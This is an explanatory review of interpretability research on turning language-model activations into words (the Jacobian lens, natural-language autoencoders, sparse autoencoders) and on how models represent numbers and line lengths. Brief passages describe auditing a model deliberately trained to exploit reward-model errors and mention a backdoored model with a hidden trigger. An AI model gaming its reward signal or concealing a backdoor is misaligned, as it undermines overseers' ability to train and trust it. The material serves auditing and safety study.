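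Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed on the line from the centre through one of the two days. They moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the sentence favoured neither day. In excerpts from web pages, the preceding text tended to shift all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

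Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in small, equal steps. When they did this at an early layer, the output changed little near each day's position and quickly between positions. When they did it close to the output, the change was smoother, which they think explains why an earlier study had found continuous behaviour. They interpret these results as evidence that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

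Weekdays are a poor example of something that words cannot capture, since seven names describe the seven states well. They are also an easy case, because the days are already separate items. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

Even if activations were spread evenly around the whole circle, seven labels, each standing for the average of its arc, would explain 93% of the variance, and twelve would explain 98%. Doubling the number of labels cuts the error to about a quarter and adds only one bit to the description. A single graded quantity is therefore easy to describe precisely, provided that the tool can recover its value. The length of the description becomes a serious problem when an explanation has to give many such values at once, which is again a problem of capacity.

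### Concepts without a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that a model may use concepts that people have never named. They assume, without trying to prove it, that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to machines and others only to humans, and even those that seem shared would probably differ on closer inspection. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose response roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name makes it easy to forget that the neuron may differ systematically from what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues add that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in models.

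The main examples come from board games. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that was very unusual by the standards of top human players, and it went on to win the game. Nobody has yet identified the general idea behind the move. In chess, researchers extracted concepts that went beyond human knowledge from the program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four leading grandmasters.

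The chess example is only partly relevant to language models. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so nothing in its training favoured concepts that match human words. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and the distinctions that help with this are often ones that people make. Hewitt and colleagues mention that changing a meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a language model's response, a behaviour that is hard to put into human terms. The state behind such a change could well lack a name, though they do not show that it corresponds to any single concept.

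Hewitt and colleagues predict that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen once machines exceed human ability, though it may have seemed to narrow as they approached it. This is their reply to the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves. The board game evidence doesn't test the prediction for models that learn from human text.

Hewitt and colleagues partly accept the objection that existing words are sufficient. They say it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, but the description could be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time and couldn't build "courthouse" from it. The Dutch word "gezelligheid" roughly means "warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship", but most people who use the word would find that translation inadequate. Hewitt and colleagues therefore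 propose coining new words, which would make such descriptions short for anyone who had learned them. Their argument is about convenience and precision, and it doesn't imply that some concepts can't be described in words.

### How concepts fit together

A list can be ambiguous even when every concept in it has a familiar name. The words "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" fit a red circle beside a blue square, but also a blue circle beside a red square. The J-lens produces such lists. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Readouts from successive layers contained "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". Their order suggests that nine was an intermediate result, but no entry shows that the model squared three or subtracted two, so a reader has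 to infer those steps from the prompt.

Labels for SAE features can also leave out how the things they name are related. If an activation were just the sum of one vector for "Alice", one for "Bob" and one for "lend", it would be the same for "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", because the order of a sum makes no difference. A model that distinguishes the two sentences must represent something more, such as a feature for "Alice as the lender". It could also keep the information at separate positions in the text, and then even an accurate description of one activation would be incomplete.

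Relations like these take few bits to specify. There are 120 ways to match five people with five cities, so identifying the right one takes about 7 bits, which ordinary sentences can easily convey. Lek and colleagues compared pairs of texts like the two about Alice and Bob and found that NLA explanations contain some information of this kind. Missing structure is therefore mainly a weakness of word lists. Prose is harder to use when there are too many relations to describe. Fifty active features form 1,225 pairs, and an explanation of how each pair interacts would soon exceed 500 tokens.

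### Why words might be enough

The strongest reason to expect that words can describe internal states is that language is compositional. People can combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of sentences, and they routinely describe things for which they have no single word. For activations, the length required even has an upper limit. Models commonly store each entry in 16 bits, so 3,584 entries take up 57,344 bits, which a text of roughly 3,300 tokens could encode exactly. Text can therefore always hold the information, although a text like this would be useless as an explanation. The constraints are length and whether a person can understand the result.

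A language model's internal states may also match words because the model takes in and produces text. The J-lens researchers suggest that a common format would also be useful in the middle layers, because the model could write an intermediate result once and many later components could read it. If this format follows the vocabulary, many of the states involved in reasoning will have a short description in words.

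Some J-lens readouts fit this idea. When the model processed only a protein's raw sequence, the J-lens readout of its activations listed the protein's biological function. When it processed code with a bug, the readout showed that it had detected the bug. In both cases, a word or two described the result of a complicated computation.

These examples are good evidence that many important states have short descriptions, but they can't show that all of them do, because the J-lens only detects directions that correspond to tokens. In the concept vectors that the researchers tested, the J-space component made up a median of 6–7% of the variance, although it largely determined what the model could report.

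### Too long, not yet found or impossible

Someone who says a state cannot be described may only mean that it has no short description. The capacity limit supports this weaker claim when the description must reproduce an activation almost exactly, and the vocabulary argument makes it plausible for concepts that would take a paragraph to define. Neither argument rules out a short description that is good enough for a particular purpose.

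In other cases, a short description exists but nobody has found it yet, and finding it can depend on the method and the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They trained an SAE and an NLA on the same general data and applied both at the same layer. The SAE features that turned up in the investigations covered individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them, reward-model bias. The NLA's explanations did mention it. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not the bias.

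A J-lens readout can also lack an everyday word for a property the model is using. Claude continued one passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, but "adjective" appeared in the readouts only when Claude was asked for the part of speech.

SAE errors suggest how much a better tool of the same kind might still find. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of the error vector with a linear function of the original activation. This predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, which suggests it includes features that smaller SAEs had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the rest stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, when the number of active features was fixed. SAEs trained on this remainder produced less interpretable features, yet the remainder still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Larger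 SAEs may therefore never explain this remainder, but a different method might.

There is much less evidence for states that no description could capture. Text can encode any activation exactly, so the claim that such states exist only makes sense if it means that no text would let a person understand the state, or that the model itself cannot express it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, so this would be a limit on what the model can report, not on what language can describe.

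The developers say it is unclear how far this problem affects NLAs, and that it has not obstructed their audits so far. They had similar difficulty interpreting the Opus NLA's small improvement on the classification test. The activation may not have contained the information, the test may have been noisy, or the information may have been hard to express even for a perfect verbalizer. A probe could show whether the activation contained the information. If it did, researchers would still have to find out whether a better verbalizer could put it into words.

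## Which internal states can a model report, and which can it use but not report?

To test whether a model can express a state, researchers can alter the state, ask the model about it and check whether the answer changes. This doesn't require training a verbalizer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies this approach to several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and uses the J-lens to decide which part of an activation to alter. In its experiments, a small part of each activation controlled most of what the model could name or carry from one reasoning step to the next. Other abilities, such as continuing a text in the right language, hardly depended on this part.

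### How the Jacobian lens works

A small increase in one entry of the activation at the word "of" would affect all later layers and, through attention, later positions. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each entry of the final layer's output changes for a small change in each entry of the activation. For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

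A Jacobian from a single prompt depends heavily on what that prompt asks. Information about France might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "euro" more likely in a question about currencies. The researchers want only the tendency that holds across contexts, such as making the word "France" itself more likely. They therefore average over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, over every position t in a text, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

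J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here ℓ is the layer. The lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then treats the result like the output of the last layer, normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable tokens form the readout. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector v for one token in the vocabulary. The larger ⟨h, v⟩ is, the higher that token ranks. Unlike SAE features, these vectors are already labeled, each by its token.

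The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J_ℓ changes nothing. Because of its training, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. One test question required the model to think of Mars to answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments below layer 58, then showed "Mars" and "red". The researchers still consider the logit lens very useful because it captures much of the same content in later layers.

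### Splitting an activation and swapping a concept

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation whatsoever. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts:

h = Σ aᵢvᵢ + r, with aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k terms

A search algorithm looks for the sum of contributions from a short list of tokens that comes closest to the state h. This sum is the J-space component, and r is the remainder. Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, meaning a fixed set of directions separate from all the others. A state made up of weak contributions from a hundred tokens would fall mostly in the remainder. A short list of tokens therefore doesn't capture a state outside the J-space, but that state may still relate to words.

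To swap one concept for another, the researchers put the J-lens vectors of the two words side by side in a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the two amounts c = V⁺h that best fit the activation, and σ exchanges them:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Swapping the "soccer" and "rugby" components of an activation turns 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" into 1 of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high in the readout just before the answer, and Claude said "Soccer". After the swap, it said "Rugby".

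### Naming a concept

This swap's success is not very surprising, because the J-lens vector for "rugby" is by construction a direction that makes the word "rugby" more likely. A better test starts from a representation that researchers obtained without the lens. For each concept, they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", saved the activation just before its response and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder, using k = 16. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance.

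The researchers repeated the naming experiment for fourteen categories, such as sports and countries, swapping only one part of the concept vectors at a time. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of each vector.

The experiment scaled all the changes to the same size. Before scaling, a component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), and the remainder is almost four times as long as that component. The experiment therefore shows which direction has more effect at equal size, but not how much each part contributes at its usual size.

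A second experiment partly addresses this by varying the strength of the added vector. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. While the model processed the user's message, they added a concept's J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning". The model then usually named the concept, and in the lightning example it did so only when it had to report the thought. The J-space component of a concept vector worked almost as well as the J-lens vector, but the rest of the concept vector produced few reports even at several times the strength.

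The remainder's small effect could still depend on the J-space, because a later layer might detect the concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space, where the model could report it. To prevent this, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unaltered run, at every layer and position. The remainder's effect then disappeared in the naming experiment and nearly disappeared in the experiment with implanted thoughts.

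### Carrying a concept into the next step

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the spider before it can recall the number of legs. "Spider" appears in the J-lens readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

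Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8". If the first swap worked by changing the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", the two swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers then split representations of intermediate concepts in the same way. For each concept, they averaged activations over prompts that suggest it through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. With k = 25, the J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

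| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item in the top five | 90 two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry into the J-space blocked | 0% | 6% |

The remainder's 28% shows that it contained usable information about the intermediate concept. Because the figure fell to 6% under blocking, most of this effect must have passed through the J-space in later layers. A state outside the J-space at one layer can therefore become reportable at a later one. Even with the J-lens vectors, the swaps failed on roughly 40% of the questions. The lens may not capture the intermediate concept well in those cases.

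A single swap can change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Across countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries, with 42 of 48, and worst for number words. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

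The J-lens readout can contain words that affect the model's answer without appearing in it, as "spider" does. Similarly, when the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the readout contained the English word "big", and swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer accordingly. Some readers think of the readout as a buffer of words the model may soon produce. This fits some cases, and the researchers acknowledge that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers, but it can't easily explain the effect of words that aren't in the answer. One outside reviewer found the evidence for such intermediate states persuasive. Another reader accepted that the lens finds meaningful directions but didn't think the experiments had revealed a separate channel for reportable information.

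### Using information without naming it

The clearest evidence that the J-space matters for some tasks and not others comes from an experiment with eight passages in different languages. The language of each passage was obvious but never named. The researchers gave the model four kinds of task and, at the question's tokens, replaced the name of the passage's language with the name of another language.

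For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were as follows:

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

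The second task is an example of flexible inference, in which the model has to do something new with the language's identity. The swap also changed the model's answer for the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and for the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, the answers to both kinds of question changed to match the new language on nearly every trial, while the swap had little effect on continuation or the detection of an inserted sentence.

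"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks. A readout can therefore correctly name something the model knows even when the model doesn't use that representation for the task. This is also evidence against the idea that the tasks differ only because some involve concepts without a single-token name, since the same word appeared in all four.

The result doesn't rule out redundancy, because the swap covered only the question. The passage itself was still in Spanish, and the model could continue from those words directly. The result may also be less stable than the eight passages suggest, since an independent attempt at the same swap produced a continuation in French, though that was a single informal trial.

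In other experiments, the model used properties whose names were missing from the readout. In one set, which includes the earlier passage that called for an adjective, the model saw the same text after two different questions, one about the next word and one about the property itself. Adjective-related tokens were among the top ten at three positions in that passage after the question about the property, and at none after the question about the next word. "Past" likewise appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place, although the model continued in the correct tense either way. The pattern was much the same for British spelling, register, tone and grammatical number.

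The label might have been absent because the model represented the property only weakly. To check this, the researchers built probes for four properties and removed the J-space component from them. They used 24 texts or code snippets for each property. Instructions to imagine a property, such as that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Examples that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A sentence in the past tense moved it by six, yet "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. The label and the property can therefore vary independently. The grammatical continuations are the evidence that the model also uses the property.

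A model may also need a concept's J-lens vector for one question about that concept but not for another. The researchers wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" between layers 38 and 54 left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector between layers 75 and 92 made "France" less likely under both instructions. The researchers suggest that the model uses the earlier representation to suppress the word and the later one to say it. Their results come from the 63 items on which the unaltered model performed both tasks reliably.

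### What the model can do with most of the J-space removed

A swap tests one concept at a time, but in a broader experiment the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a light, medium or heavy range of layers. They kept the vectors for any tokens already among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not just stop the model from giving its answer. Accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero with the heavy range. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, although the model sometimes lost information it had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

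They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation had essentially no effect on five of them: answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, the ablated model did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without ablation: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, one with written working and one without, and the ablated model did much better when it could write out the steps.

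The researchers interpret this to mean that flexible reasoning needs the J-space, while automatic processing can work without it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) relates this distinction to a theory of conscious access in humans, but states that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences.

The trivia result is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, and the full paper classifies one-step factual recall as automatic. Yet ablation severely reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Some of these questions may require more than one step, but the researchers don't offer this explanation.

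Another explanation is that the tasks differ in the kind of answer they require. In the five unaffected tasks, the model mostly had to choose between options or copy words from a passage. In the seven damaged tasks, it had to produce an answer that was not in the prompt. The ablation spared likely next tokens but could still remove words the model was planning to use later in a summary or a sonnet, so some of the damage could come from disrupted planning. The two-step swaps are better evidence about reasoning, because changing a particular intermediate concept should produce a particular new answer.

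The researchers can't yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it would be circular to claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The claim could be a finding only if there were an independent way to identify automatic tasks.

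### Does "outside the J-space" mean "impossible to verbalize"?

The J-lens has no vector for a word that takes up several tokens. "Photosynthesis" can appear only as a fragment such as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Some of the remainder may therefore be easy to put into words.

They tested this with a variant called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, subtracted the average μ for all words, and corrected for the way the entries of activations vary together:

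t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes that variation, and λI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The resulting vectors work like J-lens vectors. In a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" for the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate concept as the number of tokens in its name increased, while the template lens worked about as well for long names as for short ones.

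The template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it needs a vocabulary chosen in advance. Another variant, the oracle lens, uses a model trained to generate free-form phrases whose vectors together approximate the activation. Given code with a bug, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the specific bug. These extensions show that the single-token J-lens misses some content that can be described in a short phrase. Results with SAE features also suggest this, because in some layers the features closest to the J-space affected the next layer more strongly than the J-lens vectors did.

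Some readouts also make no sense to the researchers, even in layers where the lens usually works. They don't know whether these readouts reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise. They haven't measured how often such readouts occur, so the published examples don't show how reliable the lens would be on a new text.

In roughly the first third of the layers, almost all J-lens readouts are uninterpretable. The model may not yet have formed anything it could report, or the lens may be unable to read it. The lens uses an average linear approximation to relate each layer to the end of the model, and this approximation could be poor when many layers lie in between.

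One experiment measured activations in the early layers without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and gradually varied the proportions. The activation also changed gradually in early layers, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to its value for one country and then switched abruptly to its value for the other. J-lens readouts become meaningful at about the same depth, so the boundary is probably a real feature of the model. But this doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing the model could name.

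Outside tests of the J-lens on open models have given mixed results. In informal trials without controls, people told a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to think of sea creatures while copying an unrelated sentence, and words for sea creatures appeared in the lens readouts. A more systematic test gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The experimenter discarded every case in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, then tried to distinguish the cases where the model followed the hint from those where it did not. On 282 new examples, a score based on J-lens words did no better than counting words in the transcript. The experimenter still considered the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses, and the test covered only one property of a small model.

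Another independent experiment compared what a Llama model with 70 billion parameters could report with what an NLA could describe. The experimenter split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, injected only the remainder, and asked the model whether it noticed a thought. The model never named the concept, although the injection made the corresponding word over a billion times more likely. The NLA named it almost every time and produced no false positives in four control conditions. When the experimenter combined one concept's J-space component with another's remainder, the model named only the first concept, while the NLA named both.

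If this result holds up, a state that the model can't report can still have a short, correct description in words. The experimenter also found that reports became gradually more frequent as more of the vector counted as J-space, so there may be no sharp boundary between what a model can and can't report. But the remainders were injected artificially, and nobody has yet made the same comparison for states that arise on their own, such as the grammatical properties that Claude used without naming them.

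## How do language models represent numbers and add them?

When researchers used J-lens vectors to swap concepts in Claude, number words gave the worst results. Numbers are still a good test of verbal explanations, because every number has an exact name. If an explanation mentions "about 90" where the model is working with 95, either the activation holds only a rough value or the tool failed to recover the exact one. Telling which requires knowing what the activation contains. Researchers now have fairly detailed accounts of addition, although the accounts don't all agree.

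### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that the activation for a number a depends on nine quantities. One is the number itself, and the other eight are the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a position on a circle, and counting upwards completes one turn every T steps. The circle of period 2 separates even from odd numbers, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 100 gives the last two digits. If B(a) is the list of all nine quantities, a fixed matrix C maps it into the activation:

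h_a = C · B(a)

A line combined with one circle gives a helix, like the thread of a screw. The number helix combines a line with four circles in the same way, though it is harder to picture.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. For 36 + 59, leaving out full turns, the angles are:

| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
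| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circles with shorter periods help because neighbouring numbers on the circle of period 100 lie only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94. On the circle of period 10, neighbours lie 36° apart. If that circle gives 5 as the last digit, the circle of period 100 only has to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105, and an error of almost 18° does no harm. The line is useful for larger sums because it separates numbers such as 45 and 145, which have the same position on all four circles.

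Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this kind of robustness. As a preliminary test, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line fit very closely (R² = 0.997), but adding two numbers' positions along it and choosing the nearest number gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

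### Testing the helix

To find the periods, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regular oscillations in the activations after the first layer. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The researchers also included 100, partly because that oscillation was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. This step is somewhat fragile, since the period of 2 disappeared when they added 361, but later tests showed that the model does use that period.

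The researchers then fitted the matrix C by linear regression, separately for each layer, and used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix. They gave the model a sum with a wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for patching in the real activation. An approximation from the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by only 3.09. The helix's four circles without its line raised it by 6.83, which suggests that addition relies mainly on the circles.

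Several checks support this result. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, while one fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

The helix did nearly as well when GPT-J had to subtract 23 from a number, but not when it had to multiply a number by 1.5. In the multiplication task, the helix raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine main directions and 7.86 for the real activation. The activation therefore contains information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture and that GPT-J uses in other tasks.

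### From two helices to one

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 construct a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from research on much smaller networks. Their best evidence is that a helix for a + b, described by only nine quantities, was sometimes a better replacement for the activation at the last position than 27 of that activation's main directions. When they set all but 1% of the neurons to their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to the remaining 1% rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often at the same four periods.

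They could not find out how the model adds the angles. It has the cosine and sine of each angle, and simply adding these gives the wrong result. For 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, the combined vector would point to 270°, halfway between 216° and 324°, and not to 180°. The correct rule involves multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

With α = 216° and β = 324°, this is (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the feed-forward networks may use identities of this kind. They know which layers perform the central step, but they couldn't isolate the calculation.

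GPT-J's addition errors are consistent with it representing a number's last digit separately from its magnitude. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, since these were no more common when the last digits required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final step, because the model's scores for possible answers peak at every tenth number.

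### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Researchers who traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku found two parallel paths. One combines approximate values, such as "about 40" and "about 60", to produce a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This works as long as the rough sum is less than 5 away from the true one. The rough sum already includes the extra ten, so Claude needs no separate step for carrying the 1, although it mentions one when asked.

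The two paths match the helix well. The circle of period 10 could supply the last digit, while the line and the circle of period 100 could supply the rough size. But the Claude study followed connections between learned features rather than fitting a formula to activations. A feature that responds to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" could be a memorised fact, like an entry in an addition table, or it could cover one small region of two circles. Both descriptions would agree on this sum, so it can't show which is better.

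### Digits and heuristics

A rival proposal is that models store numbers digit by digit. Evidence for this comes from the mistakes of Llama 3 8B, which reads any number up to 999 as a single token. When the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, it was right 94% of the time if that digit was the units, 97% if it was the tens and 92% if it was the hundreds. If the model compared magnitudes, the hundreds should have been easiest, since those numbers are at least 100 apart. Its wrong answers also tended to share digits with the right answer without being close to it in value.

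The digit code and the helix overlap considerably. A circle of period 10 is a code for the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. One difference is that numbers such as 39 and 40 are neighbours on the circle of period 100 but share no digits. There is some evidence for the continuous circle in GPT-J. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it without numbers ending in 3, those numbers still appeared roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. The finding about Llama's errors in comparing numbers concerns a different model and task, so both findings could be correct.

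Nikankin and colleagues, whose work Kantamneni and Tegmark discuss, argue that models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and rely on many heuristics, each implemented by specific neurons. This account and the Clock algorithm may differ partly because they describe the model at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but if it gets this information from a helix that represents the sum, it is also part of the Clock algorithm. The two accounts conflict only if the neurons work without a shared representation of the sum.

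The Clock algorithm is harder to establish in Llama-3.1-8B. A helix describes the model's input numbers well, but the helix for the sum fits the last position less well than in the other two models. The study of heuristics also found neurons in Llama 3 8B that behave differently from those in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider it likely that Llama uses a modified version of the algorithm, perhaps because its feed-forward networks have a different design. The most detailed account of the procedure is of GPT-J, which answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, compared with 98.0% for Llama.

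Llama also seems to use its arithmetic for things other than plain numbers, such as months. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, the model works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting the result back to a month, February. On this account, it adds using its circles for ordinary numbers, rather than by moving halfway around the circle that the months form in its activations.

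A model's method for arithmetic can also change during training. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic problems with the steps written out. The model first learned to follow the steps, and later learned to retrieve intermediate results without working through them. An accurate description of its method at one point in training could therefore be wrong later, even if the answers stayed the same.

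### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of limited length. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to count characters, but its input is a list of tokens whose lengths aren't given. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

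A linear probe could predict the number of characters so far from activations after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985. This accuracy doesn't show that the model has a single direction for the count, because the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions, which capture 95% of their variance. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps nearby counts similar and most others distinct.

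Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies. Their labels alone would give only the overlap between the ranges. But the early layers don't hold an exact count either, since probes trained to identify it were typically off by about 5 characters.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters and moved the activation to the points on the curve for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the curve's dimensions greatly changed predictions only where a line break came next.

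The model also has a curve for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one of the two curves so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. The two then match most closely when the number of characters left on the line falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together estimate that number more precisely than any one of them could.

Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the predicted next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions. When they are plotted against each other, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example with 42 characters, the limit is 50, so 8 remain. An eight-letter word needs nine characters, including the space before it, so it has to go on the next line.

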